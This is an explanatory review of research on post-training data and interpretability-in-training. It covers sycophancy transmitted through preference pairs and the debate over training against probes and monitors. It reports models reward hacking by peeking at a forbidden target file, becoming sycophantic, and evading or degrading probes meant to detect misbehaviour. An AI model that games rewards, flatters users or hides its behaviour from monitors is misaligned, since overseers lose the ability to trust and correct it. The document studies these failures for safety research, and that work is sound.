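A developer can inoculate against a trait without knowing exactly which examples cause it. Tan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of secure and insecure code, with a secret trigger in front of the insecure examples. Telling the model that it misbehaves when the prompt contains "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger, even though the instruction did not name it. But someone still has to suspect that the data contains a trigger.

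### Tests with planted traits

*Anatomy of Post-Training* first tested the four methods on traits that the researchers had planted in Dolci: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance and a habit of mentioning goblins. For each trait, they rewrote the demonstration answers for 5% of prompts to show the trait. They also made new preference pairs for 5% of prompts, in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. After training on this data, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions.

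All four methods reduced the traits substantially, though filtering reduced them the least. The researchers filtered individual tokens because deleting the planted examples would have restored the original dataset. They think token filtering did worse because most of the traits are spread across a whole answer, unlike goblins, which depend on a few specific words.

These tests were easier than a real case because the researchers knew which trait to look for and estimated its direction from examples written to display it. The results were less consistent on traits that a model learns from Dolci alone.

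| Behaviour learned from Dolci | Result of intervening |
|---|---|
| Heavy formatting (bold, emoji, tables, horizontal rules, em dashes) | Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, but targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too |
| Complying with harmful requests | Reward shaping helped most consistently, and inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement |
| Inventing links to resources on sensitive topics | Fell reliably, but not to the level before DPO |
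| Praising users for nonsensical physics | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Writing questionable fan fiction | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Recognizing which benchmark a question comes from | No statistically reliable reduction |

The independence assumption failed for formatting. A linear probe for bold text, for instance, seemed to detect heavy formatting in general, so filtering tokens with it also reduced emoji and tables. Interventions using entries from the sparse autoencoder were more specific but removed less of the targeted formatting. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder had split each kind of formatting into several entries, so intervening on some left the rest untouched.

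The physics and fan-fiction behaviours each combine a type of prompt with a type of answer, and each part also occurs elsewhere in the data. For fan fiction, the researchers removed the preference pairs that matched telltale patterns, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write the stories. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the demonstration data. Other preference pairs may have amplified what the model had already learned from that data, in which case filtering the preference data alone could not have solved the problem.

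### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

OLMo 3 learns a form of sycophancy from preference pairs that hardly ever show it, so a filter would have fewer examples to find than the fan-fiction filter did. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly. They then challenged each answer with one of 11 remarks, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The average rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO on Dolci.

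Nothing in the text of the pairs explains the increase. Only 11 involve a user correcting a fact, and in these the user typically asks for an update that the model had missed. When Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, it labelled under 1% of the data as sycophantic, and more of those answers were rejected than chosen. Blank and colleagues found that when only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time. Judging by their content, training on the pairs should teach a model to resist false claims.

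The suspected cause is the choice of models that wrote the answers. Nearly half of Dolci's pairs come from *delta learning*, which takes the chosen answer from a strong model (here Qwen3-32B) and the rejected answer from a weak one (Qwen3-0.6B), so that the student learns from the difference in quality. On the same test, Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B.

When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

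r(y) = log [ p_strong(y) / p_weak(y) ].

This rewards everything that the strong model does more often than the weak one. In the earlier decomposition, it has a term for every difference between the two models, including those that don't appear in the dataset's answers. Blank and colleagues approximate the sycophancy term by the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates, which is ln 22.5, or about 3.1.

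They tested this explanation by changing the data while keeping the starting model the same.

| Preference training of OLMo 3 7B | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| All of Dolci | 32% |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 35% |
| Delta-learning pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The last two rows use the same prompts and answers but different labels. This is strong evidence that the model learns sycophancy, or resistance to it, from the contrast between the two generating models. Training on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

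The researchers also trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models. The log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates predicted the students' rates with an R² of 0.76. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a gap in general ability. It is still unknown how answers that aren't sycophantic transmit the trait.

### Why removing 30,000 pairs barely helped

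Fel and colleagues ranked Dolci's pairs with a sycophancy probe, removed the top 30,000 and retrained the model. Sycophancy fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Blank and colleagues used a different ranking to remove up to 60,000 pairs and could not reduce sycophancy. Goodfire had developed that second ranking method to trace a harmful behaviour that appeared during the preference training of OLMo 2. According to Blank and colleagues, removing 30,000 pairs there eliminated 63% of the harmful behaviour.

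The sycophancy signal seems to be spread across the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs produce the full effect, so a developer could delete over 70% of Dolci at random without reducing sycophancy. Removing 30,000 pairs still leaves about 230,000. The researchers also found no small subset that caused most of the sycophancy, which would have made filtering workable. They used another method to select the 25,000 pairs that should promote sycophancy most, and with OLMo's usual training settings these had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs.

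The probe also had little to detect in Dolci. Adding its direction to the model's activations made the model more sycophantic, so the direction was meaningful. But the Dolci tokens that activated it most looked much like those that activated random directions. Fel and colleagues also had a language model describe what the direction responded to, without telling it what the direction was for, and most of the descriptions mentioned formatting or sentence boundaries.

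In Fel and colleagues' comparison, reward shaping and inoculation prompting did no better than filtering. All three reduced sycophancy only by losing a corresponding part of DPO's improvements, much as a lower learning rate would. This may be because, when neither answer in a pair is sycophantic, an instruction to be sycophantic favours both about equally, so A in the DPO loss above is near zero and there is nothing to cancel. Fel and colleagues also suspect that these methods need some sign of the behaviour in the data.

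Two other methods did better. Steering during training had moderate success. The second method leaves the preference pairs unchanged and adds a penalty to the loss, based on how much the model's preference between two answers depends on the sycophancy direction. This kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO while preserving the gains on benchmarks.

### Does preference training cause sycophancy in general?

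OLMo 3's jump from 12% to 32% comes from one test, and other tests show a much smaller change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage in three families of open models, including OLMo 3 7B.

| Test of OLMo 3 7B | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after a short challenge (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% |
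| Gives up a correct answer in maths or medicine after escalating rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% |

In Yang and colleagues' tests, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training (DPO). The first two tests measure similar behaviour, but the rebuttals in the second include arguments and citations. The model gave in to those rebuttals most of the time before DPO. DPO may mainly have made the model yield to weaker pressure.

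Both studies found that Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic under challenge during DPO. The answers in its preference data came from a mixed pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced them with answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO more than doubled Tülu 3's sycophancy rate. So whether preference training increases this kind of sycophancy can depend on which models generated the answers.

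Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three families, the chosen answers in the data lay slightly further along a sycophancy direction on average than the rejected ones. A small average difference across a very large number of pairs is consistent with a diffuse signal, which would leave few individual pairs for a filter to single out.

An audit can miss much of what a dataset teaches. *Anatomy of Post-Training* reports few clearly sycophantic answers in Dolci beyond the physics examples. Yet in Blank and colleagues' experiments, training on Dolci more than doubled the sycophancy rate of Tülu 3's fine-tuned model, which is built on the same Llama model the audit used.

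A filter removes only the examples in which the interpretability tool detects a concept, so any other examples that teach it remain. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. Whether or not filtering with a probe counts as training against it, low probe scores on the remaining data are weak evidence that the data is harmless. Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. Developers have to test those models for sycophancy, because reading the answer pairs won't reveal a difference between them.

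## When does changing the data count as optimizing against the tool?

A developer who filters preference pairs with a sycophancy probe, or penalizes a model for depending on a sycophancy direction, is using an interpretability tool to shape the model. Many people in AI safety object to this on principle because developers will need the same tools later to check the trained model. How far the objection applies to data changes depends on how the tool's score influences the model.

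### The argument for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2022. He wrote that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. In March 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*: developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on what an interpretability tool shows about that method. He was responding to an OpenAI paper about monitoring models' written reasoning, and critics have since applied his rule to probes.

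The argument has four steps:

1. Some misbehaviour leaves no sign in a model's output, so developers need readers to find it.
2. A model can lower a reader's score by dropping the misbehaviour or by continuing it in a form that the reader misses.
3. If misbehaviour pays off on the training task, hidden misbehaviour earns more than good behaviour, and enough training will find it.
4. The developers then lose their reader, perhaps without noticing, because a well-behaved model and a fooled reader both give a clean score.

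Suppose honest work earns a model an average reward of 0.7 and cheating earns 1.0, and the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever a probe detects cheating. Cheating then earns less than honest work if the probe detects it (0.5), but still earns more if the probe misses it (1.0).

As long as readers are imperfect, a model could lower the score either by giving up the misbehaviour or by hiding it. On some tasks, though, honest work earns as much reward as hidden misbehaviour. Whether training finds the hidden kind also depends on how much pressure the developer applies. Mowshowitz himself describes a model that gives up a hack under light pressure and learns to fool the monitor only under much more. Losing one reader also matters less if others still work. Models trained against probes have sometimes evaded them, but that doesn't mean every use of a probe in training creates this danger.

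### A narrower test

Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's information that affects any model as the forbidden kind of optimization pressure. Under that definition, deleting a single document differs from applying a penalty at every training step only in amount. But the two also differ in kind, as a thought experiment illustrates.

A procedure optimizes against a probe if it favours a model in which the probe can't read a concept over one in which it can, when both models write the same text and use the concept equally.

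This test depends on what a procedure rewards, not on whether the probe still works afterward. A probe can fail after training that never involved it, and it can keep working despite optimization pressure. That pressure is *direct* if gradients flow through the probe's score into the activations it reads, and *indirect* if the score affects training only through rewards, the choice of data, or the choice between finished models.

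| Procedure | Pressure | Does it favour the unread model? |
|---|---|---|
| Diversifying the data without consulting a probe | None | No |
| Filtering the data once with a frozen model's probe | Indirect | No |
| Filtering, retraining and reading the new model, in a loop | Indirect | Yes, more so with each round |
| Choosing among finished models by their probe readings | Indirect | Only if the team prefers the model with the fewest alarms |
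| Using the probe's score as a reward | Indirect | Yes, if the probe reads the model in training |
| Sending gradients through the probe | Direct | Yes |

### Diversifying or filtering the data once

If the chatbot team adds varied requests without consulting its probe, the probe's scores can't influence which model it ends up with. But if the team trains a model on each of ten mixtures of requests and keeps the one with the best probe score, it is optimizing against the probe by selection, even if no score was used during training.

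Filtering uses a probe, but it doesn't optimize the new model against that probe, because the filtering is finished before training starts. The team runs the existing texts through a frozen model, removes those that score above a threshold, and then trains the new model on the rest. The filter's decisions depend on the texts and the frozen model, so the new model can't change them. The readable model and the unread one assign the same probability to every token, so they have the same loss on the filtered data and training doesn't favor either.

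The filter still leaves in the harmful examples that the probe misses. Suppose a dataset contains 900 openly harmful examples and 100 that present the harm as fiction, and the probe catches 95% of the open ones and 10% of the fictional ones. Filtering leaves 45 open examples and 90 fictional ones. The number of harmful examples falls by 86%, but the fictional share rises from 10% to 67%. Any harmful behaviour that the new model still learns will lean towards fiction, which the probe detects poorly. If the same probe has similar blind spots on the new model, a clean reading there is weak evidence of safety, even though training never rewarded evasion. The team would learn more from a second probe fitted on examples that include fiction.

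### Preference pairs ranked by a probe

A probe can also create preference data. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They scored the replies with a toxicity probe on the model's own activations, labelled the lowest-scoring reply as chosen and the highest-scoring one as rejected, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they ranked replies with a classifier that reads only the text.

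They did all the scoring before training began, so later changes in the model's activations could not affect the pairs. By the test above, this is the same kind of procedure as filtering once.

They tested whether toxicity was still readable afterwards using both held-out probes, fitted before training, and refitted probes. Neither kind was used in the ranking. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

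| Who ranked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes used for ranking also kept working, with AUROCs of 0.977 to 0.987, as one would expect if training on the pairs did not favor evading the probes.

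Surprisingly, toxicity became harder for a probe to detect after training that didn't use one. Wehner and Fritz hypothesize that learning from probe-ranked pairs requires a model to keep the distinction the probe detects, while learning from a text classifier's ranking doesn't. The results are noisy because they come from a single run, and the toxicity rates are based on only 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model had stopped representing its replies as toxic or had only stopped writing toxic ones. But if the result holds up, a developer can strictly follow Mowshowitz's rule and still end up with a weaker probe.

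### Filtering in a loop

Filtering starts to undermine the probe when the team uses the probe on each new model and changes the data again based on the result. The team then keeps correcting the problems the probe detects, while those it misses remain.

Suppose each round of training creates 90 problems that the probe can detect and 10 that it can't, and the team then fixes 80% of all the detectable problems present. After ten rounds, about 22 detectable problems and 100 undetectable ones remain. Without the corrections, there would have been 900 detectable problems and the same 100 undetectable ones. The corrections have removed most of the problems, but they have also made the probe nearly useless as a check, because more than four-fifths of the remaining problems are ones it can't detect.

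In this example, corrections based on the probe only remove problems. In practice, a correction might also turn a problem the probe can detect into one it can't, which would make the loop worse. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection, in which further training keeps producing new bad behaviours and the tools keep removing those they can detect. The post argues that the danger comes from many generations of this, in contrast to training on interpretability once.

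The same loop can arise without any filter. When developers use a monitor to find a cheat, they usually fix the training environment so that the cheat no longer works. OpenAI researchers quoted by Mowshowitz said such fixes could put "a very slight evolutionary pressure" on the model's written reasoning, though they had not yet found evidence of it. Avoiding this pressure completely would be hard, because developers could never act on what a reader finds.

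### Choosing among finished models

A team might train several models on different data and choose one by its probe readings. The chatbot team wants harmfulness to be readable, so it would choose the model with the highest AUROC. But that model may represent harmfulness clearly without using it, or it may have scored highest by luck. If 16 models all have a true AUROC of 0.90 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.01, the best score will be about 0.918 on average. Measuring the chosen model again on fresh examples corrects for the luck.

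A team worried about deception would instead choose the model with the fewest alarms. This does favour models that the probe can't read, because a deceptive one would look as good as an honest model. But the team can only choose among models that training has already produced, which limits the pressure towards unreadable ones.

To find the limit, rank all the models that training might produce by their scores, and let u be the share that scores lower than a given model. For one model picked at random, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n models has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must then score lower. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

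∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For 16 models this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats (2.65 bits), and ties between models can only lower it. The density is never greater than 16, so choosing among 16 models can't make any kind of model more than 16 times as likely. If one model in 1,000 is deceptive and unread, the chance of choosing such a model is at most 1.6%, but if one in ten is, the chance can reach 81%. The limit is reassuring only when unread misbehaviour is rare before selection. Gradient training has no comparable limit, because it can keep changing a model until the score is low.

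MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, makes a similar distinction with simpler numbers. Suppose 10% of a developer's ideas produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models one at a time until one passes, Bayes' rule gives

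P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If the developer instead trains against the test, and a tiny change to the weights is enough to fool it, MacDermott expects the figure to stay near 10%, because models that would have failed learn to pass while staying misaligned. To illustrate the difference, he imagines two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a phrase. The other announces the phrase on a poster round the corner, so the first passer-by looks up the translation.

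The 50% figure depends on favourable assumptions. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the result is about 2%. One commenter on the post expects ideas to succeed or fail together, which would make trying more of them less helpful. MacDermott also concedes that in practice developers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, rather than choosing at random, and that this brings back the loop. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to his post, adds that ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment to some degree, so the boundary between measures for training and measures for validation is partly a matter of choice.

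### What a gradient through the probe adds

In the remaining two procedures the probe's score enters the training objective. Fel and colleagues show how they differ by working out the gradient of a penalty ω on what a model writes. For a prompt x, the model writes a text τ with probability π(τ | x), and the probe gives token t a score sₜ. A function ρ turns the score into a cost, and γ, a number up to 1, makes later tokens count less. The gradient with respect to the model's weights is

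∇ω = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(sₜ) ∇ log π(τ | x) ] + E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ′(sₜ) ∇sₜ ].

The ∇ log π term makes high-scoring texts less likely. The ∇sₜ term changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score.

For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p = 0.4 and a harmless one otherwise. The probe's score is s = 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for the harmless one. The penalty is ω = p·s = 0.4, and its gradient is s∇p + p∇s. Training can halve the penalty by lowering p to 0.2, so that the model does less harm, or by lowering s to 0.5, so that the probe responds less to the same harm.

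A developer who uses the score only as a reward treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, so the ∇s term disappears. The unread model would still receive a higher reward than the readable one for the same text. But a model encodes a text in only one way at any given moment, so training compares different texts, not different encodings of the same text, and the activations change only as a side effect.

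Such side effects can still add up. Fel and colleagues note that the probe's scores keep shifting as the weights change. In a footnote to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes points out that if a model happens to deceive in a way that doesn't trigger the probe, the reward will reinforce that deception, even though no gradient pushed the model to find it.

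### The Countdown experiment

Fel and colleagues tested both procedures on Countdown, a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on it with reinforcement learning. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. The exact target was in a separate file, which the model was told not to open. The model could earn the full reward by opening the file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

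With ordinary reinforcement learning, the rate of peeking rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Subtracting a score along a random direction from the reward made no difference. Discarding attempts in which the model peeked worked in only one of three runs. But when the researchers subtracted a score based on the model's internal representation of forbidden actions, peeking almost stopped within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. This was true whether or not gradients flowed through the score.

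The two versions had different effects on the original probe. The researchers ran held-out transcripts from the untrained model through each trained model and measured the probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions. Training with gradients through the score lowered this from 0.98 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the other versions it was between 0.87 and 0.90. Refitted linear probes scored 0.97 to 0.98 on every trained model the researchers tested.

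Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so part of the fall to 0.57 could come from all the scores shifting without changing their order. The change in behaviour is not in doubt, because the researchers measured peeking by whether the model opened the file, which doesn't depend on any probe. The change also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, which the models had never trained on. The untrained model peeked in 30% of these puzzles, the model from ordinary reinforcement learning in 99%, and the models with a penalized internal score in at most 0.4%.

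### The harmfulness experiment

In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues used internal scores to make two models less willing to answer harmful requests. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that no longer refused such requests. The researchers compared two methods. An earlier method sends gradients through a probe and refits the probe after every update. The other uses a reward based on a difference-of-means direction in a frozen copy of the original model. For each method, the table shows the least harmful version that kept 95% of the model's usefulness and answered at least 80% of safe prompts.

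| Training | Harmfulness score (Mistral, Llama) | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.71 | 98%, 98% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Gradients through the probe | 0.16, 0.19 | 98%, 90% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.01 | 80%, 86% | 0.84, 0.85 |

The reward made the models less harmful, and the original probe still worked almost as well as before, but the models also refused more safe requests. When training used gradients through the probe, refitted linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates, so a new probe could still detect harmfulness. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, which means it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

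The two methods differ in several ways, including the direction they use, but two further comparisons suggest that the gradient caused the damage. When the earlier method's probe was used as a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. Adding a penalty with gradients through the original probe to a training run that otherwise left the activations alone lowered the AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting had only one run.

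The damage isn't always this large. Wehner and Fritz also fine-tuned Gemma on toxic comments with a penalty whose gradients flowed through a frozen toxicity probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after the same fine-tuning without the penalty. The penalty hardly affected behaviour either, with 35% of replies toxic instead of 38%.

These experiments are a mild test of the argument for a ban, because hidden misbehaviour could not earn extra reward in either one. The Countdown model could earn the full reward honestly, and in the harmfulness experiment no task reward favoured harmful answers. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, thinks such training should work best when a model has an acceptable way to do well, because the probe then only has to be harder to break than that alternative is to learn. The probe has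 to withstand everything training can find if breaking it is the only way to do well. A harder test would use a task on which cheating earns more reward than honest work can.

### Readers kept for testing

The most common proposal for keeping a check on the model is to leave some interpretability tools out of training and save them for testing. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little computation, such as sparse autoencoders, then testing the finished model with slower ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents that do interpretability research. Testing can use far more computation because it happens only once, before release.

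How much a held-out reader helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the reader used in training. In MacDermott's example, half the models that passed the first test were misaligned. If a second test had the same accuracy and independent errors, 90% of the models that passed both would be aligned. If the second test also passes half of the misaligned models that passed the first, that share is only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 50%.

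Probes on the same model can fail together. In the harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues applied the penalty at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards, because the gradient also changes the layers below the probe. A held-out probe a few layers away would have offered little protection. Goodfire acknowledges a broader problem, which is that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so several could fail at once on a model that violated it. The company therefore puts more hope in flexible readers such as activation oracles. Researchers could measure how much these failures overlap by training a model organism against one reader and recording how far each of the others' performance drops on whatever misbehaviour remains.

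Refitting a probe after training, a different safeguard, worked in all the experiments above that sent gradients through a probe. But it requires correctly labelled examples, which are easy to get for toxicity and hard to get for deception. Nanda also worries about refitting a probe repeatedly *during* training, since each new probe adds pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe. In the harmfulness experiment, a new linear probe still worked after 50 updates with constant refitting, though a longer run might turn out differently.

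Another way to protect the probe is to run it on a frozen copy of the old model. The new model writes a text, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations. Changes in the new model's activations can't affect the score unless they change the text. Goodfire reports that it used this method to reduce hallucinations over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations afterward.

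Training can still produce texts that the frozen copy scores wrongly. When Fel and colleagues continued the harmfulness training, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless. A frozen copy also can't show why the new model wrote something. It can score a text as honest, but that score doesn't reveal whether the new model was honest only because it detected a test. Nanda cites such questions as a main reason for using internals in training, so using a frozen scorer protects the probe but loses some of that benefit.

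### The dispute over the rule

The two sides disagree mainly about what developers should do while the evidence is thin, and less about the experiments. Nanda argues that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no basic reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. He expects some uses of internals in training to damage the tools that read them, and wants researchers to find out which. He also doubts that the tools the ban would protect are reliable yet, since he trusts no existing lie detector. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 survey of the arguments, likewise concludes that developers should decide which measures to train on and which to keep for evaluation.

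A commenter on Nanda's post replied that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning and then the internals, but one who trains on the internals has nothing further to check if the signs of misbehaviour disappear. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to work until somebody proves that it hides misbehaviour, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda answered that internals can be checked in many ways, and one may still work when another fails. Another commenter guessed that reinforcement learning would spoil more probes than gradients through a single probe would. So far, experiments by Fel and colleagues suggest the opposite.

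Byrnes sides with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz on language models, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect any bad thought. He makes an exception for a hypothetical system that, unlike a language model, stores its beliefs and desires separately. If the tool reads only the beliefs and the reward changes only the desires, training has no direct way to corrupt what the tool reads.

A review posted in July 2026 takes a middle position. It argues that developers shouldn't rule out using any measure in training in advance, as long as they keep others for validation that don't fail together with the ones used in training. It considers the "most forbidden" label a useful reminder to be careful, but says people too often apply it without asking how a method works. This position is hard to apply because nobody yet has a good way to estimate how strongly two measures' failures are correlated.

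The argument centres on Goodfire's proposal to split what a model would learn from each example into named parts and keep only the wanted ones. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a critical post from February 2026, calls this an instance of the forbidden technique. The post grants that choosing among parts of a gradient is structurally different from penalizing bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference matters. Goodfire concedes that naive training against a probe teaches a model to fool the probe, and that its own remedies need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

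The company also sells a platform for this kind of training. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with two of the company's leaders, reports that the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Fel and colleagues work there, so most of the evidence that rewards leave a probe intact and gradients damage it comes from a company with a financial interest in the answer. They have published their code and report the damage as well as the successes. They also say it is unknown whether their mostly favourable results will hold for the largest models and longest training runs.

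## Where a concept goes when training penalizes one way of encoding it

In the language-model experiments, when gradients through a probe made that probe less accurate, a refitted probe could usually still detect the concept, so the model was still encoding it, but in a different way. Fel and colleagues studied where the concept goes using image classifiers, which let them control how well an unwanted concept predicted the label. They changed the loss or the activations rather than the data, but their results still matter for data-level interventions because the pressure to rebuild a suppressed concept depends on how useful that concept is for fitting the training data.

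### Birds whose backgrounds give away the answer

The classifier had to tell landbirds from waterbirds in images of birds on land or water backgrounds. The standard training set for this test has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, according to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). About 5% of the birds are therefore on the "wrong" background. In the version Fel and colleagues built, all 2,066 training images showed a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did.

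*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when two features, such as shape and colour, both predicted the label perfectly, one was always much easier to decode from the trained network. The other was sometimes harder to decode than from an untrained network.

Fel and colleagues tested their classifiers on 256 new birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and reported the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% because it would misclassify every mismatched bird. DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, reached 51.6% after ordinary training on the matched images, so it was using both the bird and the background.

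To reduce the model's reliance on the background, the researchers showed each of 64 birds on both water and land and computed the difference of means between the two versions. They then added a penalty to the loss for any dependence of the output on that direction, which they recomputed every 100 training steps. Worst-group accuracy rose to 93–97.7% with the penalty at the last layer, depending on its form, and to 85.9–93.8% with the penalty at layer 9. The method needed no species labels for the 64 birds, but it did need pairs of images in which only the background changes, which the training images lacked.

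The original background probe failed in some of these runs but not others. Fel and colleagues found three explanations for the failures, each with a different pattern across the first three of their monitoring levels.

| What happened to the concept | Original linear probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding: it moved to a new direction | Gets worse or fails | Works | Works |
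| Nonlinear code: it survives only in combinations of activations | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Erasure: the layer stopped representing it | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Re-encoding

When the researchers kept the penalty on the original direction instead of recomputing it, the classifier began encoding the background along a new direction that the penalty didn't cover. Recomputing the direction helps only if it happens faster than the classifier can shift its encoding. With updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the classifier's use of the background grew back between updates.

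An original probe can also fail after training without a penalty. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, although the information was intact. An affine map (a matrix and a constant) fitted on paired activations, without concept labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. A developer whose probe stops working therefore needs a comparison model given the same training without the penalty. In the bird experiment, the background direction barely moved in the comparison model, so the penalty probably caused the shift.

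### Erasure

Several of the penalties are the average of (g·a)², where g is how steeply the output changes along the background direction and a is how far the activation lies along it. If g = 2 and a = 3, the penalty is 36, and halving either number lowers it to 9. Training can lower g, so that the later layers stop reading the background, or lower a, so that the earlier layers stop writing it.

Fel and colleagues found that a technical detail of the penalty determined whether the model only stopped using the background or also stopped encoding it. A penalty on g alone left the activations for land and water backgrounds clearly separated. Under the product penalty, with the direction regularly updated, the average activations for the two backgrounds merged within each species. The researchers then varied how much gradient could flow through a. With little or none, the background stayed as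 readable as after ordinary training, but above a critical amount the original probe abruptly became unable to detect it.

Calling the second result "erasure" can overstate it. In one set of runs with the product penalty on DINOv2, refitted linear and nonlinear probes both fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.84, which means much of the information survived. In ResNet-50, another vision network, the background stayed linearly readable under the same penalty.

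### A nonlinear code

The third outcome appeared when the researchers used LEACE, which gives every class the same average activation, to remove the background at layer 9 while the whole network continued to train. Afterwards, the original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 at that layer and a refitted one had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe was still above 0.98. Two layers later, both linear probes worked again.

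The land and water images had the same average activation at layer 9, but their activations spread out in different directions around that average. This is the same kind of encoding as in the four-point example, and later layers can turn it back into a direction.

An ordinary network unit produces a code like this without special training. Suppose a unit outputs a + b, or zero if that sum is negative, where b = ±1 is the concept and a = ±2 is another feature. When a = 2, changing b from −1 to 1 raises the output from 1 to 3. When a = −2, the output is zero either way, so the average rise is 1. Linear erasure removes this average effect. Changing b then raises the output by 1 when a is positive and lowers it by 1 when a is negative. These effects average to zero, so a linear probe can't detect b, but a later layer that also has access to a can correct the sign and recover b.

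Fel and colleagues confirmed this in small untrained networks. After linear erasure, a linear probe could not detect the concept, but a nonlinear probe still explained 94% to 95% of its variance. Training under repeated erasure strengthened this nonlinear code, and the later layers learned to use it.

### Why the encoding grows back

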